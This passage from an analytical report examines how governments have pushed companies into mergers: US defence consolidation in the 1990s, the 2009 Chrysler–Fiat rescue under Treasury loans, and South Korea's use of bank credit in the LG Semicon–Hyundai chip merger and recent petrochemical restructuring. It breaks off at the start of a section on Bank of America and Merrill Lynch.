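The Pentagon also helped pay for the mergers. Many weapons contracts reimburse a company's costs and add a profit, so the company has little incentive to close surplus plants. Suppose closing a factory costs $100 million and saves $40 million a year. Most of the saving goes to the Pentagon through lower bills, while the company bears the closing cost. If the Pentagon reimburses the $100 million, the company no longer loses money by closing the factory, and the Pentagon's savings exceed its payment after two and a half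 years.

In 1993 the Pentagon agreed to let merged companies charge restructuring costs to their contracts, including the costs of severance pay, moving equipment and closing plants. *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1997), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), described the policy as controversial. Congress soon prohibited payment until a senior defence official certified in writing that the projected savings were based on audited data and should lower the Pentagon's overall costs (GAO, *Defense Restructuring Costs*).

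GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1998) examined seven combinations, including Northrop's with Grumman and Lockheed's with Martin Marietta. The companies estimated that they had spent $1.2 billion on restructuring and eliminated about 18,000 jobs. *Contractor mergers save DoD billions* (Saldarini, 1998) put the Pentagon's share of the restructuring costs at $856 million.

In return, the Pentagon expected to save $3.3 billion between 1993 and 2000, after subtracting its share of the costs. By late 1998, it estimated it had already saved $2.1 billion. About 70% of the expected savings came from the merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta.

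These are the Pentagon's own estimates. GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998) found that selected restructuring projects had lowered operating costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, but that there was no feasible way to calculate a precise figure. The estimates also leave out Raytheon's purchases and Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas. They count only savings from restructuring, so they would miss any later rise in prices or drop in weapon quality caused by having fewer bidders.

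The payments put mild pressure on companies to merge. A company that stayed independent did not lose anything it had been receiving, but it might have to compete with a rival whose plant closures the Pentagon had paid for.

### From 51 prime contractors to five

The most quoted measure of the consolidation is a fall from 51 aerospace and defence prime contractors to five. A prime contractor deals directly with the government instead of supplying another contractor. The Department of Defense took the figure in its 2022 report from a federal commission on the aerospace industry, which reported in 2002. The five are Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing.

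The 46 companies that dropped out of the count did not all go bankrupt, and many of their factories and design teams carried on under new owners. Companies other than the five also sell major weapons to the Pentagon. The same report lists Huntington Ingalls for warships, Oshkosh for military trucks and Bell Textron for helicopters. Counts of the companies that make each type of weapon are more useful than the overall figure, because they show how many bidders the Pentagon can hope for.

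| US contractors able to supply | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In missiles, aircraft and launch vehicles the whole decline had happened by 1998. Shipbuilding continued to consolidate afterwards.

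### Did the Pentagon force these mergers?

The first reason to doubt the dinner's influence is that consolidation had already begun. Hughes bought General Dynamics' missile business in 1992, and Martin Marietta agreed to buy General Electric's aerospace division that November, months before the dinner. Executives could see what the defence budget meant for their companies without Perry telling them.

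Companies also competed to buy one another, which suggests that they were willing buyers. Martin Marietta had a deal to acquire Grumman in 1994 until Northrop outbid it. The longer record supports this. The Department of Defense cites a 2018 study which found that mergers and acquisitions in the industry averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year when US defence spending was falling, compared with $4.5 billion a year in the nine years of growth after the attacks of September 2001.

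However, falling demand is hard to separate from government pressure when the demand comes from the government. In November 1996, for example, the Pentagon eliminated McDonnell Douglas from the competition to build the Joint Strike Fighter, the largest aircraft programme in prospect. A month later, the company agreed to merge with Boeing. The contract decision may well have done more to end its independence than anything officials said at the dinner.

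But there is no sign that the Pentagon rejected the McDonnell Douglas design to produce a merger, and defence spending fell because the Soviet Union had collapsed. The government was not using the rejection or the spending cuts as a lever to bring about mergers. Brown held back a contract until two particular airlines combined, whereas the Pentagon in 1993 neither named partners nor tied a contract to a merger.

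Lower spending therefore explains most of the consolidation. The dinner and the payments probably made it faster, because directors learned from them that the cuts would last, that waiting for a recovery was unwise, and that their most important customer was unlikely to object to a merger. How much faster is unknown, because no comparable industry went through the same cuts without the encouragement. None of the large mergers of the 1990s was clearly compelled.

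### Stopping Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman

The companies learned the limit of this encouragement only after agreeing to a merger that exceeded it. In July 1997 Lockheed Martin agreed to buy Northrop Grumman in a deal worth more than $11 billion, including debt, and shareholders of both companies approved it. In March 1998 the Justice Department, with the Pentagon's support, sued to block the deal.

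The two companies competed directly in military aircraft and in several kinds of electronics, including radar and systems that protect aircraft from missiles. Only three companies could still supply fixed-wing military aircraft, and the purchase would have left only Lockheed Martin and Boeing. The government also worried that Lockheed Martin, as both a builder of aircraft and a supplier of their electronics, could favour its own electronics over better ones from outside or withhold important parts from a rival aircraft builder. Lockheed Martin abandoned the purchase in July, before the case came to trial.

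Lockheed Martin could fairly complain that the government had changed its position on mergers. Five years earlier, officials had urged the industry to consolidate, and the Pentagon had then helped pay for the merger that created the company. But nobody had promised to approve every later deal, and the government's interest had changed. When there were eight aircraft makers and the budget was shrinking, a merger could save the Pentagon money, but once only three makers were left, another merger threatened to remove a bidder it needed.

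The government also had a far stronger tool for stopping this merger than it had ever had for starting one. It could ask a court for an order binding both companies, whereas in 1993 it could only advise companies to merge and pay them to do so.

### What the Pentagon thinks now

The Pentagon came to see the consolidation as a problem. In a 2022 report, it called for closer scrutiny of defence mergers and easier entry for new suppliers. It acknowledged that studies had not found a strong link between consolidation and higher programme prices, but warned of fragile supply chains and weaker incentives to innovate. Robertson (2024), in *The Pentagon wants industry to transform again to meet demand. Can it?*, wrote that the industry the Pentagon had once thought too large to sustain was now too small to increase production quickly.

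The change of administration in 2025 did not restore the old view. That November Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of weapons buying and criticised a system dominated by a few prime contractors with limited competition. The war with Iran in 2026 made changes to the industry more urgent, according to *Iran war adds pressure to Pentagon’s procurement transformation* (Brest, 2026). The Pentagon has also brought in businessmen to change how it negotiates with defence companies (Stassis, 2026, *Hegseth aims to cut through the bureaucracy with ‘Deal Team Six’*). In October it announced seven initiatives on drones, supply chains and other matters, and Cancian (2026) judges in *Reshaping Defense* that all of them face a long process.

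Consolidation has also reduced the Pentagon's bargaining power as a customer. The Pentagon reported in 2022 that three sources supplied 90% of its missiles. Missile makers still have few other customers, but the Pentagon cannot drop one of the three without risking a shortage, much as Roosevelt could not do without the airlines. It can more easily drop a supplier it can replace, which is one reason it was able to exclude the AI developer Anthropic.

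## Rescue loans with conditions: Chrysler and Fiat in 2009

In 2009 the US Treasury used conditional loans to put the carmaker Chrysler under the management of its Italian rival Fiat. A government can offer such loans when a company is running out of cash and private lenders have turned it away. That company may have only weeks to find a partner or leave the business, whereas defence companies had years after the Pentagon's warning in 1993.

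### The merger Treasury would not fund

Before the Fiat deal, in October 2008, Chrysler's owner, the private equity firm Cerberus, was negotiating a merger with General Motors (GM). The two sides had settled the major issues by 29 October, according to a Reuters report quoted in *GM-Chrysler Major Acquisition Issues Resolved* on the finance blog Calculated Risk (2008). But they still needed money. GM wanted about $10 billion from the government, and Cerberus was trying to refinance $9 billion of Chrysler's debt.

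Two days later, CNNMoney's *Treasury says no aid for GM, Chrysler* (2008) reported that Treasury had refused to help. *Chrysler GM Merger Talk Cool as Deal Sans Goverment Aid* (Chakravorty Das and Krolicki, 2008) cited three people with direct knowledge of the merger talks, who said the refusal had brought them to an impasse. *GM Turned down by Government* (Calculated Risk, 2008) quoted a New York Times report that President George W. Bush's administration preferred to speed up a $25 billion loan programme for fuel-efficient cars.

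Most of this comes from unnamed sources, so it is hard to tell how close the companies came to merging. If the reports are right, both sides wanted the merger, but it stalled because the only available lender refused to finance it.

### Four billion dollars and a deadline

GM and Chrysler lost a combined $39 billion in 2008, and by December neither could pay for its daily operations. The House of Representatives passed a bill to lend them money, but the Senate did not. President Bush then turned to the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a $700 billion fund that Congress had created that autumn for the financial system. Chrysler received $4 billion on 2 January 2009, according to the Yale New Bagehot case study *The Rescue of the US Auto Industry, Module A*.

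The loan was for three years, but Treasury could end it early if Chrysler failed to produce a workable plan. Chrysler had to submit a first version by 17 February. It also had to try to cut its unsecured public debt by two-thirds and seek concessions from its union, the United Auto Workers. The government could reject any transaction worth more than $100 million.

Yale New Bagehot's *The Rescue of the US Auto Industry, Module C* describes three options in Chrysler's plan: restructure and stay independent, form an alliance with Fiat, or close down. Chrysler therefore proposed the alliance itself, but it had also asked for money to carry on alone.

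President Barack Obama's administration ruled out independence on 30 March. It concluded that Chrysler could not afford the investment it needed to compete, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Obama Administration New Path to Viability for GM & Chrysler* (2009). Treasury would provide enough cash for 30 days while Chrysler completed a deal with Fiat. If it succeeded, the government would consider lending up to $6 billion more. If it failed, and found no other viable partner, it would get nothing further. Treasury set six conditions:

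- Chrysler had to eliminate most of its secured debt and all of its unsecured debt and shares, apart from ordinary credit from suppliers.
- The union had to agree to larger concessions than the January loan required.
- Chrysler and Fiat had to show in detail how the business would generate cash and repay taxpayers on time.
- The restructured company could need no more than $6 billion in Treasury loans.
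- Dealers and customers had to have a reliable source of credit for buying Chrysler's cars.
- Chrysler needed a credible way to carry all this out, for which Treasury suggested a fast bankruptcy.

Treasury also changed the terms between the two carmakers. Under the February plan, Fiat would have started with 35% of Chrysler and could have reached 55%. Treasury objected that Fiat might gain a majority before taxpayers got their money back. Fiat settled for 20%, with the right to earn another 15% by meeting targets such as building a 40-mile-per-gallon car in the United States. Fiat could not take control until Chrysler had repaid its government loans. For its first stake, Fiat contributed technology, managers and access to its dealers abroad instead of cash.

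The hardest negotiations were with the lenders who held $6.9 billion of senior debt, secured on nearly everything Chrysler owned. On 28 April the holders of 70% of this debt agreed to accept $2 billion for the whole amount, or about 29 cents on the dollar. A settlement outside bankruptcy needed every lender's agreement, and a group of investment funds refused. Chrysler filed for bankruptcy on 30 April.

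Treasury announced the same day that Chrysler had met its conditions, although, according to Yale New Bagehot, the results did not fully match them. Treasury committed $6.64 billion in new lending to the restructured company, more than its own limit. It held firm on the deadline but was willing to relax the other terms once a deal was close.

### How the bankruptcy sale worked

A large American company usually reorganises under chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. It drafts a plan and discloses its finances, its creditors vote on the plan, and a judge decides whether to confirm it. Section 363 offers a quicker way. It lets a bankrupt company sell property outside the ordinary course of business, after notice and a court hearing but without a creditors' vote on a full plan. That property can include almost the entire company. The buyer chooses which debts to take on, and the old company distributes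 the sale price among the remaining creditors.

Fiat formed a new company, usually called New Chrysler, which bought Chrysler's factories, brands and selected contracts with dealers and suppliers. New Chrysler paid $2 billion in cash, borrowed from Treasury, and took over about $29 billion of the old company's roughly $50 billion in liabilities. The old company passed the $2 billion to the senior lenders and wound down.

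The judges accepted the fast sale because delay was expensive. Chrysler had shut its factories, and the bankruptcy court found that it was losing nearly $100 million of its value as a working business every day. *In re Chrysler, LLC* (2009), the opinion of the federal appeals court in New York, compared the company to a melting ice cube. Fiat could also walk away if the sale had not closed by 15 June. The sale closed on 10 June.

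Three Indiana state funds, two of them pension funds for police officers and teachers, tried to stop the sale. They held $42 million of the senior debt, less than 1% of the total. A buyer can take secured property free of a lender's claim if the lender consents, and the Indiana funds did not. But their loan agreements let an agent act for all the senior lenders on the instructions of those who held most of the debt. Holders of 92.5% told the agent to accept, according to the government's brief to the Supreme Court, *Indiana State Police Pension Trust v. Chrysler, LLC* (Kagan, West and colleagues, 2009). The funds' contracts therefore bound them to the sale.

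The funds replied that the government had bullied the majority. They and their allies called themselves the "Chrysler Non-TARP Lenders", which set them apart from lenders that had taken rescue money and might want to stay on good terms with Treasury. The Second Circuit found no support in the record for the claim of bullying. It thought the majority had sensibly taken $2 billion rather than risk a liquidation that might have paid nothing.

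### Who got what

The ownership shares announced in the U.S. Treasury's *Obama Administration Auto Restructuring Initiative* (2009) differ from those at closing.

| Owner of New Chrysler | Announced, 30 April 2009 | At closing, 10 June 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Union retirees' health trust | 55% | 67.69% |
| Fiat | 20%, plus up to 15% to earn | 20% |
| US Treasury | 8% | 9.85% |
| Canada and Ontario | 2% | 2.46% |

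Both columns describe the same deal. The announced shares are what the trust and the governments would hold after Fiat earned its extra 15%. Until then, they split that 15% in proportion to their holdings, so the trust held 67.69% rather than 55%.

The trust gave up a claim of about $8 billion in exchange for its shares and a $4.6 billion note. Despite its majority stake, it could choose only one of the nine directors, while Treasury chose four. Fiat's chief executive, Sergio Marchionne, took charge of Chrysler. The previous owners, Cerberus and the German carmaker Daimler, lost their shares and the $2 billion they had lent the company.

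Treasury eventually lost about $2.9 billion of the roughly $10.5 billion it put in. The Congressional Research Service's *TARP Assistance for Chrysler* puts the shortfall at about $1.3 billion when interest, fees and the sale of Treasury's shares are also counted. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which monitored the rescue fund, found that Treasury had bargained aggressively but was unlikely to recover its full investment.

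### The creditors' objection

The three funds, which called themselves the Indiana Pensioners (2009), asked the Supreme Court to rule that section 363 could not serve as a "side door" around the protections of chapter 11. Bankruptcy law normally requires senior creditors to be paid in full before junior ones receive anything. The funds argued that Chrysler's senior lenders had received what they might expect from a liquidation, while unsecured creditors got more than $20 billion in cash, notes and shares. They had also complained that the short timetable and restrictive bidding rules kept rival buyers away.

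The government answered that liquidation would be worse. Chrysler's expert estimated that it would raise at most $800 million, less than 12 cents for each dollar of senior debt, and the objectors offered no valuation of their own. The bankruptcy judge found that the shares in New Chrysler reflected the government's loans and Fiat's technology and management, none of which had belonged to the old company. Some legal scholars add that Treasury behaved like any other lender to a bankrupt company. Such lenders routinely attach conditions, and the law sets no limit on them beyond the judge's approval.

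The government had the better case on the financial question, because nobody else made a bid. The comparison with other lenders is weaker. A bank finances a bankrupt company to get its money back, so it has little reason to favour workers or suppliers more than the business requires. Treasury's team did not expect to recover what it lent Chrysler during the bankruptcy, and it had political reasons to protect jobs, so it could offer terms that no bank would have.

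The courts left the main questions open. The Supreme Court let the sale proceed in June 2009 but in December vacated the lower courts' judgments as moot, so they set no precedent. The Second Circuit did not decide whether Treasury could lawfully spend money meant for financial institutions on a carmaker, because it held that the Indiana funds lacked standing to raise the issue.

### Ford, General Motors and the pressure on Chrysler

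Ford faced the same collapse in car sales, but it had borrowed $23.5 billion from private lenders in 2006, before credit became scarce. It took no rescue loan, partly because the Ford family feared that its stake would shrink. Ford therefore never had to persuade Treasury that it could survive alone, although it did use other federal programmes, including a loan of about $5.9 billion to develop fuel-efficient cars.

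GM did take rescue loans, and Treasury rejected its first plan on the same day as Chrysler's. Treasury gave GM 60 days to write a better plan and did not ask it to find a partner. GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, stepped down, and the company began replacing most of its board. After a bankruptcy sale similar to Chrysler's, the US government owned 60.8% of the new GM.

Treasury had as much power over GM as over Chrysler, and it used that power to change who ran GM. It believed GM could recover without a merger, so it did not demand one. Officials did consider having GM take Chrysler's best brands in 2009, which would have cost taxpayers less than the Fiat deal but saved fewer American jobs.

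Chrysler's merger was compelled in the sense that Treasury refused to fund an independent Chrysler and rewrote the terms with Fiat. But this involved almost no coercion, because Chrysler would have gone into liquidation without Treasury's money. It also involved little coercion by Zimmerman's test, which is whether the government kept the company from something better. Chrysler had discussed alliances with 15 companies, including GM, Toyota and Volkswagen, and Fiat's was the only offer left. The terms of the $4 billion loan in January stated from the start that further help depended on an acceptable plan, which weakens the argument that the loan had led Chrysler to expect more.

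### The loan that finished the Queen Mary

Britain had made a similar bargain 75 years earlier. In December 1931 Cunard, the leading British shipping line on the North Atlantic, stopped building the liner later named the *Queen Mary*. The Depression had turned Cunard's profits into losses, and the company had already spent about £1.5 million on the ship. *The British State and North Atlantic Shipping 1921–1939* (Kobayashi, 2025) shows from government archives that ministers refused to help mainly because the Treasury had lost money on earlier loan guarantees for shipping.

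Cunard had twice passed up the chance to buy its weaker rival, White Star. In February 1932 a civil servant advised it to combine its request for aid with an offer for White Star's Atlantic ships. Cunard did so, but the government still refused aid.

Ministers changed their minds after a report that December by Lord Weir, an industrialist who often advised them. His report showed that Britain's share of first-class passengers on the North Atlantic had fallen from 52% in 1926 to 33% in 1931, while foreign lines were building faster ships with state help. Weir recommended that the government back a loan for Cunard only if the two companies merged their Atlantic businesses. Neville Chamberlain, the chancellor of the exchequer, adopted the condition in March 1933. He later explained that persuasion came naturally to those with "the power of the purse" (Hansard, 1934).

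The plan suited Cunard, whose board accepted Weir's report in full, although Time described both companies as reluctant. White Star's secured creditors protested more strongly. Their representative, Lord Essendon, complained that White Star was being sacrificed so that Cunard could get its loan, and he proposed a new company to own both fleets.

The resolution in Hansard (1934) allowed for such a company and for loans of up to £9.5 million: £3 million to finish the ship, £1.5 million for working capital, and the rest available for a second liner. Cunard took 62% of the shares and White Star 38%, according to The Post's *Atlantic Merger*. White Star's creditors may have won a better form of merger by objecting, but they could not keep the line independent.

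Cunard had more choice than Chrysler. It could have left the ship unfinished until trade recovered, as the Treasury had first expected. White Star was nearly bankrupt and much less able to refuse.

### Why a last lender has power, and when it loses it

A lender of last resort has power over a borrower because nobody else will lend. Chrysler's vice chairman told the bankruptcy court that only the US government would finance the company, and that without its money Chrysler would have to liquidate. In normal times, a private lender that asked for a merger would probably lose the customer to another bank.

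Such a lender can also lend a little at a time. Treasury gave Chrysler enough money for 30 days, so the company had to meet the next set of demands before it had recovered. American bankruptcy law also helped Treasury, because it lets a judge place a new loan ahead of existing secured debt. Treasury's loan during the bankruptcy had the first claim on most of the old company's assets if the sale collapsed.

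But a government also suffers if it carries out a threat to let a company fail. Chrysler's liquidation would have eliminated about 300,000 jobs, and two-thirds of its suppliers also supplied GM. A company that knows this may doubt the threat. Chrysler still had reason to take it seriously, because several of Obama's advisers thought closing Chrysler might help GM and that saving it was hard to justify on economic grounds.

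The government's power over a borrower ends when the borrower can raise money elsewhere. New Chrysler returned to profit and in May 2011 repaid loans that were not fully due until 2017. The repayment allowed Fiat to take control, and by late July Fiat had bought out the American and Canadian governments. In January 2014 it bought the rest of the union trust's shares for $3.65 billion and became the sole owner. Treasury could no longer have stopped the companies from separating, but by then Fiat had no reason to give up Chrysler.

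A government using a rescue loan to force a merger therefore has to secure the merger while the company is still desperate for money. Most companies never become that desperate, and an AI developer would only if private investors stopped funding it. A government can apply pressure earlier and for longer if it also influences the company's other lenders, as South Korea's government has influenced creditor banks.

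## State influence over bank credit: South Korea's chip and petrochemical mergers

At the end of 1998, South Korean banks stopped making new loans to the chipmaker LG Semicon because it was resisting a merger with its rival Hyundai Electronics, and they discussed recalling its existing loans. Unlike Chrysler, LG Semicon still had lenders it could lose by refusing. Its owner gave in within two weeks. In 2025 the government took a milder approach with petrochemical producers, offering new loans and tax relief to those that agreed to combine plants and cut capacity.

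### How the 1997 crisis gave the state power over credit

Large family-controlled groups called chaebols dominated Korean business and relied heavily on debt. At the end of 1997 the Daewoo group owed almost five times its equity. That winter a financial crisis forced the country to seek a rescue from the International Monetary Fund, and bad loans to companies left many banks close to failure.

The state took over much of the banking system to keep it running. By early 1998 it had nationalised two of the six largest commercial banks, according to the economist Yung Chul Park. The state deposit insurer began putting capital into the largest banks that January (Kulam 2020). A new regulator, the Financial Supervisory Commission (FSC), oversaw the banks and decided which could keep operating. In mid-1998 five banks failed its review, and stronger banks absorbed them. Bankers therefore had good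 reason to do what the government wanted, even at banks it did not own.

The government then made the banks responsible for reforming their borrowers. The 64 largest groups signed agreements with their main creditor banks to improve their finances, according to the FSC's *Corporate Restructuring* (1998).

The biggest groups still had some alternatives to bank loans. In the second quarter of 1998 the top five issued 61% of new corporate debt, according to *The Korean Financial Crisis of 1997* (Lee, 2011). Kyu-Sung Lee was finance minister at the time, so he knew the events well but had an interest in how they looked. That July the FSC limited how much of one group's short-term debt banks and investment trusts could hold. The stated aim was to leave more credit for small companies and to spread risk, but the limits also made it harder for a large group to replace a bank loan. Borrowing abroad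 was difficult too, because rating agencies still rated Korean government debt below investment grade.

### The Big Deal and the chip companies

Officials believed the chaebols had built too many factories in the same industries. Under the "Big Deal" programme, the groups would swap or merge businesses so that each could concentrate on what it did best.

President Kim Dae-jung and the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, agreed in July 1998 that the companies should arrange these deals themselves. When little happened, the industry ministry named ten industries as candidates in August, and the federation produced plans for seven. The government was unhappy with the plans for semiconductors and power plant equipment, and in October it said it would start forcing restructurings and closures in December unless the plans improved.

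LG Semicon and Hyundai Electronics both relied on DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, and its price had collapsed. In the first half of 1998, LG Semicon lost 249 billion won and Hyundai Electronics lost 330 billion, according to the rating agency Standard & Poor's (The Auto Channel, 1998). The agency thought a merger might save money on research, administration and marketing but would leave the new company with substantial excess capacity.

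Neither company wanted to be the junior partner. They agreed that one would get 70% of the merged business and the other 30%, and that the American consultancy Arthur D. Little would assess which should be in charge.

On 7 December the government, the five largest chaebols and their creditor banks agreed on deadlines. The FSC's *Agreement for the Restructuring of the Top 5 Chaebol* (1998) gave the chip companies until 25 December to settle who would run the merged business. If they failed, the banks would stop new loans to "the corporation responsible for the unsatisfactory outcome" and withdraw its existing ones. The agreement's other industry plans had no similar penalty.

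The wording mattered because the penalty would fall on only one of the two companies. Until the consultants reported, each company had reason to fear being blamed. On 24 December the consultants recommended that Hyundai take control and the 70% stake. After that, Hyundai could insist on the result, while LG risked losing its bank credit.

### LG's refusal and surrender

LG rejected the report and prepared to sue Arthur D. Little in Massachusetts. It also proposed that the creditors take 30% of the merged company in exchange for writing off debt, with LG and Hyundai splitting the rest. Hyundai would accept only the consultants' recommendation, Tech Monitor reported.

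The creditors then voted unanimously to freeze new lending to LG Semicon, according to the Dutch trade paper Computable's *Banken weigeren kredietverlening aan tegenstribbelend LG Semicon* (1999). Bae Chan-byung, the president of LG Semicon's largest creditor, said they did so because the company was not cooperating with the merger. His statement is strong evidence of compulsion because it attributes the freeze to the merger rather than to the chipmaker's debts and losses, which might well have led banks to cut lending anyway.

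A freeze on new loans hurts a chipmaker gradually, as it runs short of money for new equipment. A recall of existing loans is much more dangerous, because the company must repay them at once and cannot sell a chip factory in a few weeks. LG Semicon owed an estimated $3.9 billion. Chaebol companies commonly guaranteed one another's debts, so a default at LG Semicon might have spread to the rest of the LG group.

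A default would also have lost the banks money, and the government was already paying to repair them, so LG had some reason to doubt that they would carry out a full recall. But on 6 January 1999, before any full recall, LG's chairman, Koo Bon-moo, met President Kim and agreed to let Hyundai take over LG Semicon. A presidential spokesman said Koo had been "tormented" before deciding, Mike Newlands reported in Tech Monitor. LG said it agreed because it did not want to be an obstacle to industrial restructuring, according to Tech Monitor.

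LG chose to sell its entire holding instead of keeping a minority stake. It asked for cash and for half of the $6.2 billion that Hyundai expected the merger to save. It wanted Hyundai to keep all 9,600 employees for at least five years, according to Computable's *LG Semicon ligt toch weer dwars* (1999).

In April Hyundai and LG agreed on a price of 2.56 trillion won, or about $2.1 billion, for a stake in LG Semicon that the European Commission put at 59%. When LG handed over the shares in July, Hyundai gave it a promissory note for 1 trillion won, according to SK hynix's *Hyundai Receives 91.22 Million LG Semicon Shares on July 7*. Hyundai's instalment payments ran until December 2002, Tech Monitor reported.

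The price was about twice what LG's shares had been worth in January. Newlands also reported that several sources believed the government had promised LG control of Dacom, the country's second-largest telecoms company. If the government did make this unconfirmed promise, LG gave in to a mixture of threat and reward. The merger was still involuntary, since LG had wanted to keep the business and banks cut off its credit for trying. But because the price was good, LG's owners may have lost much less money than the severity of the threat suggests.

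The rest of the Big Deal went less smoothly. Samsung was supposed to trade its car business for Daewoo's electronics business, but the swap collapsed in June 1999 because the two groups disagreed about what Samsung Motors was worth. Hyundai and Samsung also planned to merge their petrochemical businesses at Daesan with money from the Japanese company Mitsui, but that deal fell through in February 1999 over Mitsui's conditions. In December the industry ministry nevertheless declared the restructuring of all seven industries practically finished. For petrochemicals, it counted a promise to sign a preliminary agreement with Mitsui as the result.

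### From Hyundai Electronics to SK hynix

The merged chip company started operating in October 1999. Hyundai had also bought the carmaker Kia, and the two purchases helped push the group's debt to 79 trillion won.

By early 2001 Hyundai companies were short of cash, and critics accused the government of steering bank support to them. In its *Response to Media Coverage on Hyundai Group Companies* (2001), the FSC said the creditor banks had agreed to help voluntarily, but complained that several were not keeping to the agreement. The government evidently found it easier to get banks to freeze one company's credit than to get all of them to keep lending to a risky borrower.

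The chip company took the name Hynix in March 2001 and separated from the Hyundai group that August. BBC News reported that nine foreign banks had threatened to declare it in default because of the separation. Korean officials had much less influence over these lenders.

In 2002 the creditors wanted Hynix to sell its memory business to the American chipmaker Micron for $2.9 billion. Hynix's board refused, and the finance minister called the decision "regrettable and embarrassing for the government", according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). The creditors could have converted bonds into a 75% stake and replaced the board. By converting debt into shares, a lender can become an owner and gain a say over mergers that lasts longer than a threat to recall a loan.

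The sale to Micron never happened, and the creditors, led by Korea Exchange Bank, restructured Hynix's debts, according to Euromoney's *Korea: How Hynix emerged from the perfect storm*. In December 2008, when Hynix was asking its creditors for more loans, a ministry spokesman said the government could not organise the support itself because that would break World Trade Organization rules, according to Kim (2008), in *Creditors Positive on Extra Hynix Loans*. The SK group bought control of Hynix in 2012, and the company, now SK hynix, became a leading supplier of memory for AI chips.

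This recovery is weak evidence that the merger was wise, because it came more than a decade later, under a different owner and after lenders had reworked the company's debts. The cost of buying LG Semicon probably made the 2001 crisis worse. But two smaller chipmakers might both have failed in the same slump, and nobody can know how LG Semicon would have done on its own.

### Petrochemicals since 2025: support for those that cut

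By 2025, Korea's petrochemical industry had too much capacity again, mainly because of new plants in China and the Middle East. Its basic product is ethylene, which is used mostly to make plastics. Companies make ethylene by heating naphtha, a liquid derived from oil, in large plants called crackers.

In August 2025 the government and the producers signed a voluntary agreement to cut ethylene capacity by 2.7 to 3.7 million tonnes a year, or 18% to 25% of a total of about 14.7 million tonnes that included a large plant still under construction. The government left the companies to propose their own combinations and attached a support package to each plan it approved. *Lotte and HD Hyundai cut, S-Oil expands* (Hong, 2026) describes the companies' progress as of late November 2026.

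| Site | Main companies | Planned cut, tonnes a year | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daesan | Lotte Chemical, HD Hyundai | 1.10 million | Merged on 1 September |
| Yeosu, first plan | Yeochun NCC, Lotte Chemical | 1.39 million | Approved in July; merger due in the first half of 2027 |
| Yeosu, second plan | LG Chem, GS Caltex | None yet | LG Chem aimed to submit a plan by the end of the year |
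| Ulsan | S-Oil, SK Geo Centric, Korea Petrochemical | None yet | Stalled |

At Daesan, where the 1999 merger had failed, Lotte Chemical split off its plant and merged it into HD Hyundai Chemical, raising its stake in that company from 40% to 50%. The merged company, H&L Advanced, plans to idle Lotte's cracker for three years, which would reduce the company's capacity from 1.95 million tonnes to 0.85 million. Each owner agreed to put in 600 billion won, and the government promised more than 2.1 trillion won in support. But Lee Seung-yong (2026) noted in the business paper Newsway that the companies had published no timetable for the cut when they merged.

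The merging companies did not get an antitrust waiver. Competition officials began a preliminary review in November 2025 at the companies' request and approved the merger in August 2026 (Lee Han-eol, 2026, *"Daesan No. 1" passes with conditions*). Because the merger reduced the number of domestic producers of two plastics from four to three, H&L Advanced must keep its domestic price changes for these plastics in line with export prices for five years and supply every grade that Korean customers request during that time.

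Lee Han-eol's *Yeosu petrochemical restructuring approved* (2026) sets out the support for the first Yeosu plan in detail:

- Creditor institutions will lend 450 billion won in new money and postpone repayment of existing debts.
- Companies that sell assets can defer corporate tax on the gains for five years and then pay over another five, instead of four and three.
- They can set past losses against all of their taxable profit, up from 80%, and pay 75% to 100% less in local taxes on the restructuring.
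- Imported naphtha is free of tariffs until the end of 2026.

The approved cuts total 2.49 million tonnes, which is below the lower end of the target. They include a Yeochun NCC cracker with a capacity of 0.47 million tonnes that had been idle since August 2025, so formally closing it does not reduce supply any further. Yeochun NCC has not set a date for stopping the second cracker in its plan.

The dispute at Ulsan is about S-Oil's Shaheen project, a plant under construction that will add 1.8 million tonnes of capacity in stages from January 2027. That would offset 72% of the cuts approved elsewhere. S-Oil argues that it makes no sense to cut back a new and efficient plant. SK Geo Centric and Korea Petrochemical do not want to plan cuts at their older plants without taking Shaheen into account.

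### Threatening old loans and promising new ones

Refusing to merge would have left LG worse off than if the government had never asked, whereas a petrochemical producer that refuses to cut keeps its business and only misses out on the support. It may even gain from the programme, because cuts by its competitors should raise the price of its products. The vice industry minister, Moon Shin-hak, acknowledged this problem in July when he called for every site to take part "without free riding".

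However, the promise becomes a threat if banks that would normally have renewed a producer's loans now require an approved plan. Yeochun NCC's owners had to raise 545 billion won to repay some of its debts, so the company was probably less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests.

The offer also becomes less attractive when business improves. Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports in *Petrochemical overhaul faces renewed urgency as margins slide again* that margins recovered briefly in 2026 because of war, then fell back below break-even by July, renewing the pressure to restructure.

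The threat to LG worked within days, while fifteen months of promises had produced one completed petrochemical merger. But this comparison overstates how effective the threat was, because the government in 1998 faced a financial emergency, had only two chip companies to deal with, and had already spent months trying to get them to agree. The petrochemical programme requires cuts from many companies at three sites.

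The Korean state still owns important lenders, including the Korea Development Bank, which financed Korean Air's takeover of Asiana, so it could probably threaten a petrochemical company's credit. But S-Oil's main shareholder is the Saudi oil company Aramco, which could replace Korean loans more easily than LG could in 1999.

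## Pressure on directors: Bank of America and Merrill Lynch in 2008

LG gave in because banks had cut off its credit. In December 2008 US officials put more personal pressure on Bank of America, warning its chief executive, Ken Lewis, that he and the directors could lose their positions if the bank backed out of buying the investment bank Merrill Lynch.

The evidence is unusually good because the main participants later testified. *Bank of America* (Cuomo, 2009), a letter to Congress and federal regulators from New York's attorney general, attaches parts of Lewis's deposition and the minutes of two board meetings. A House committee also questioned Lewis, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke under oath.

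### The clause that might have ended the deal

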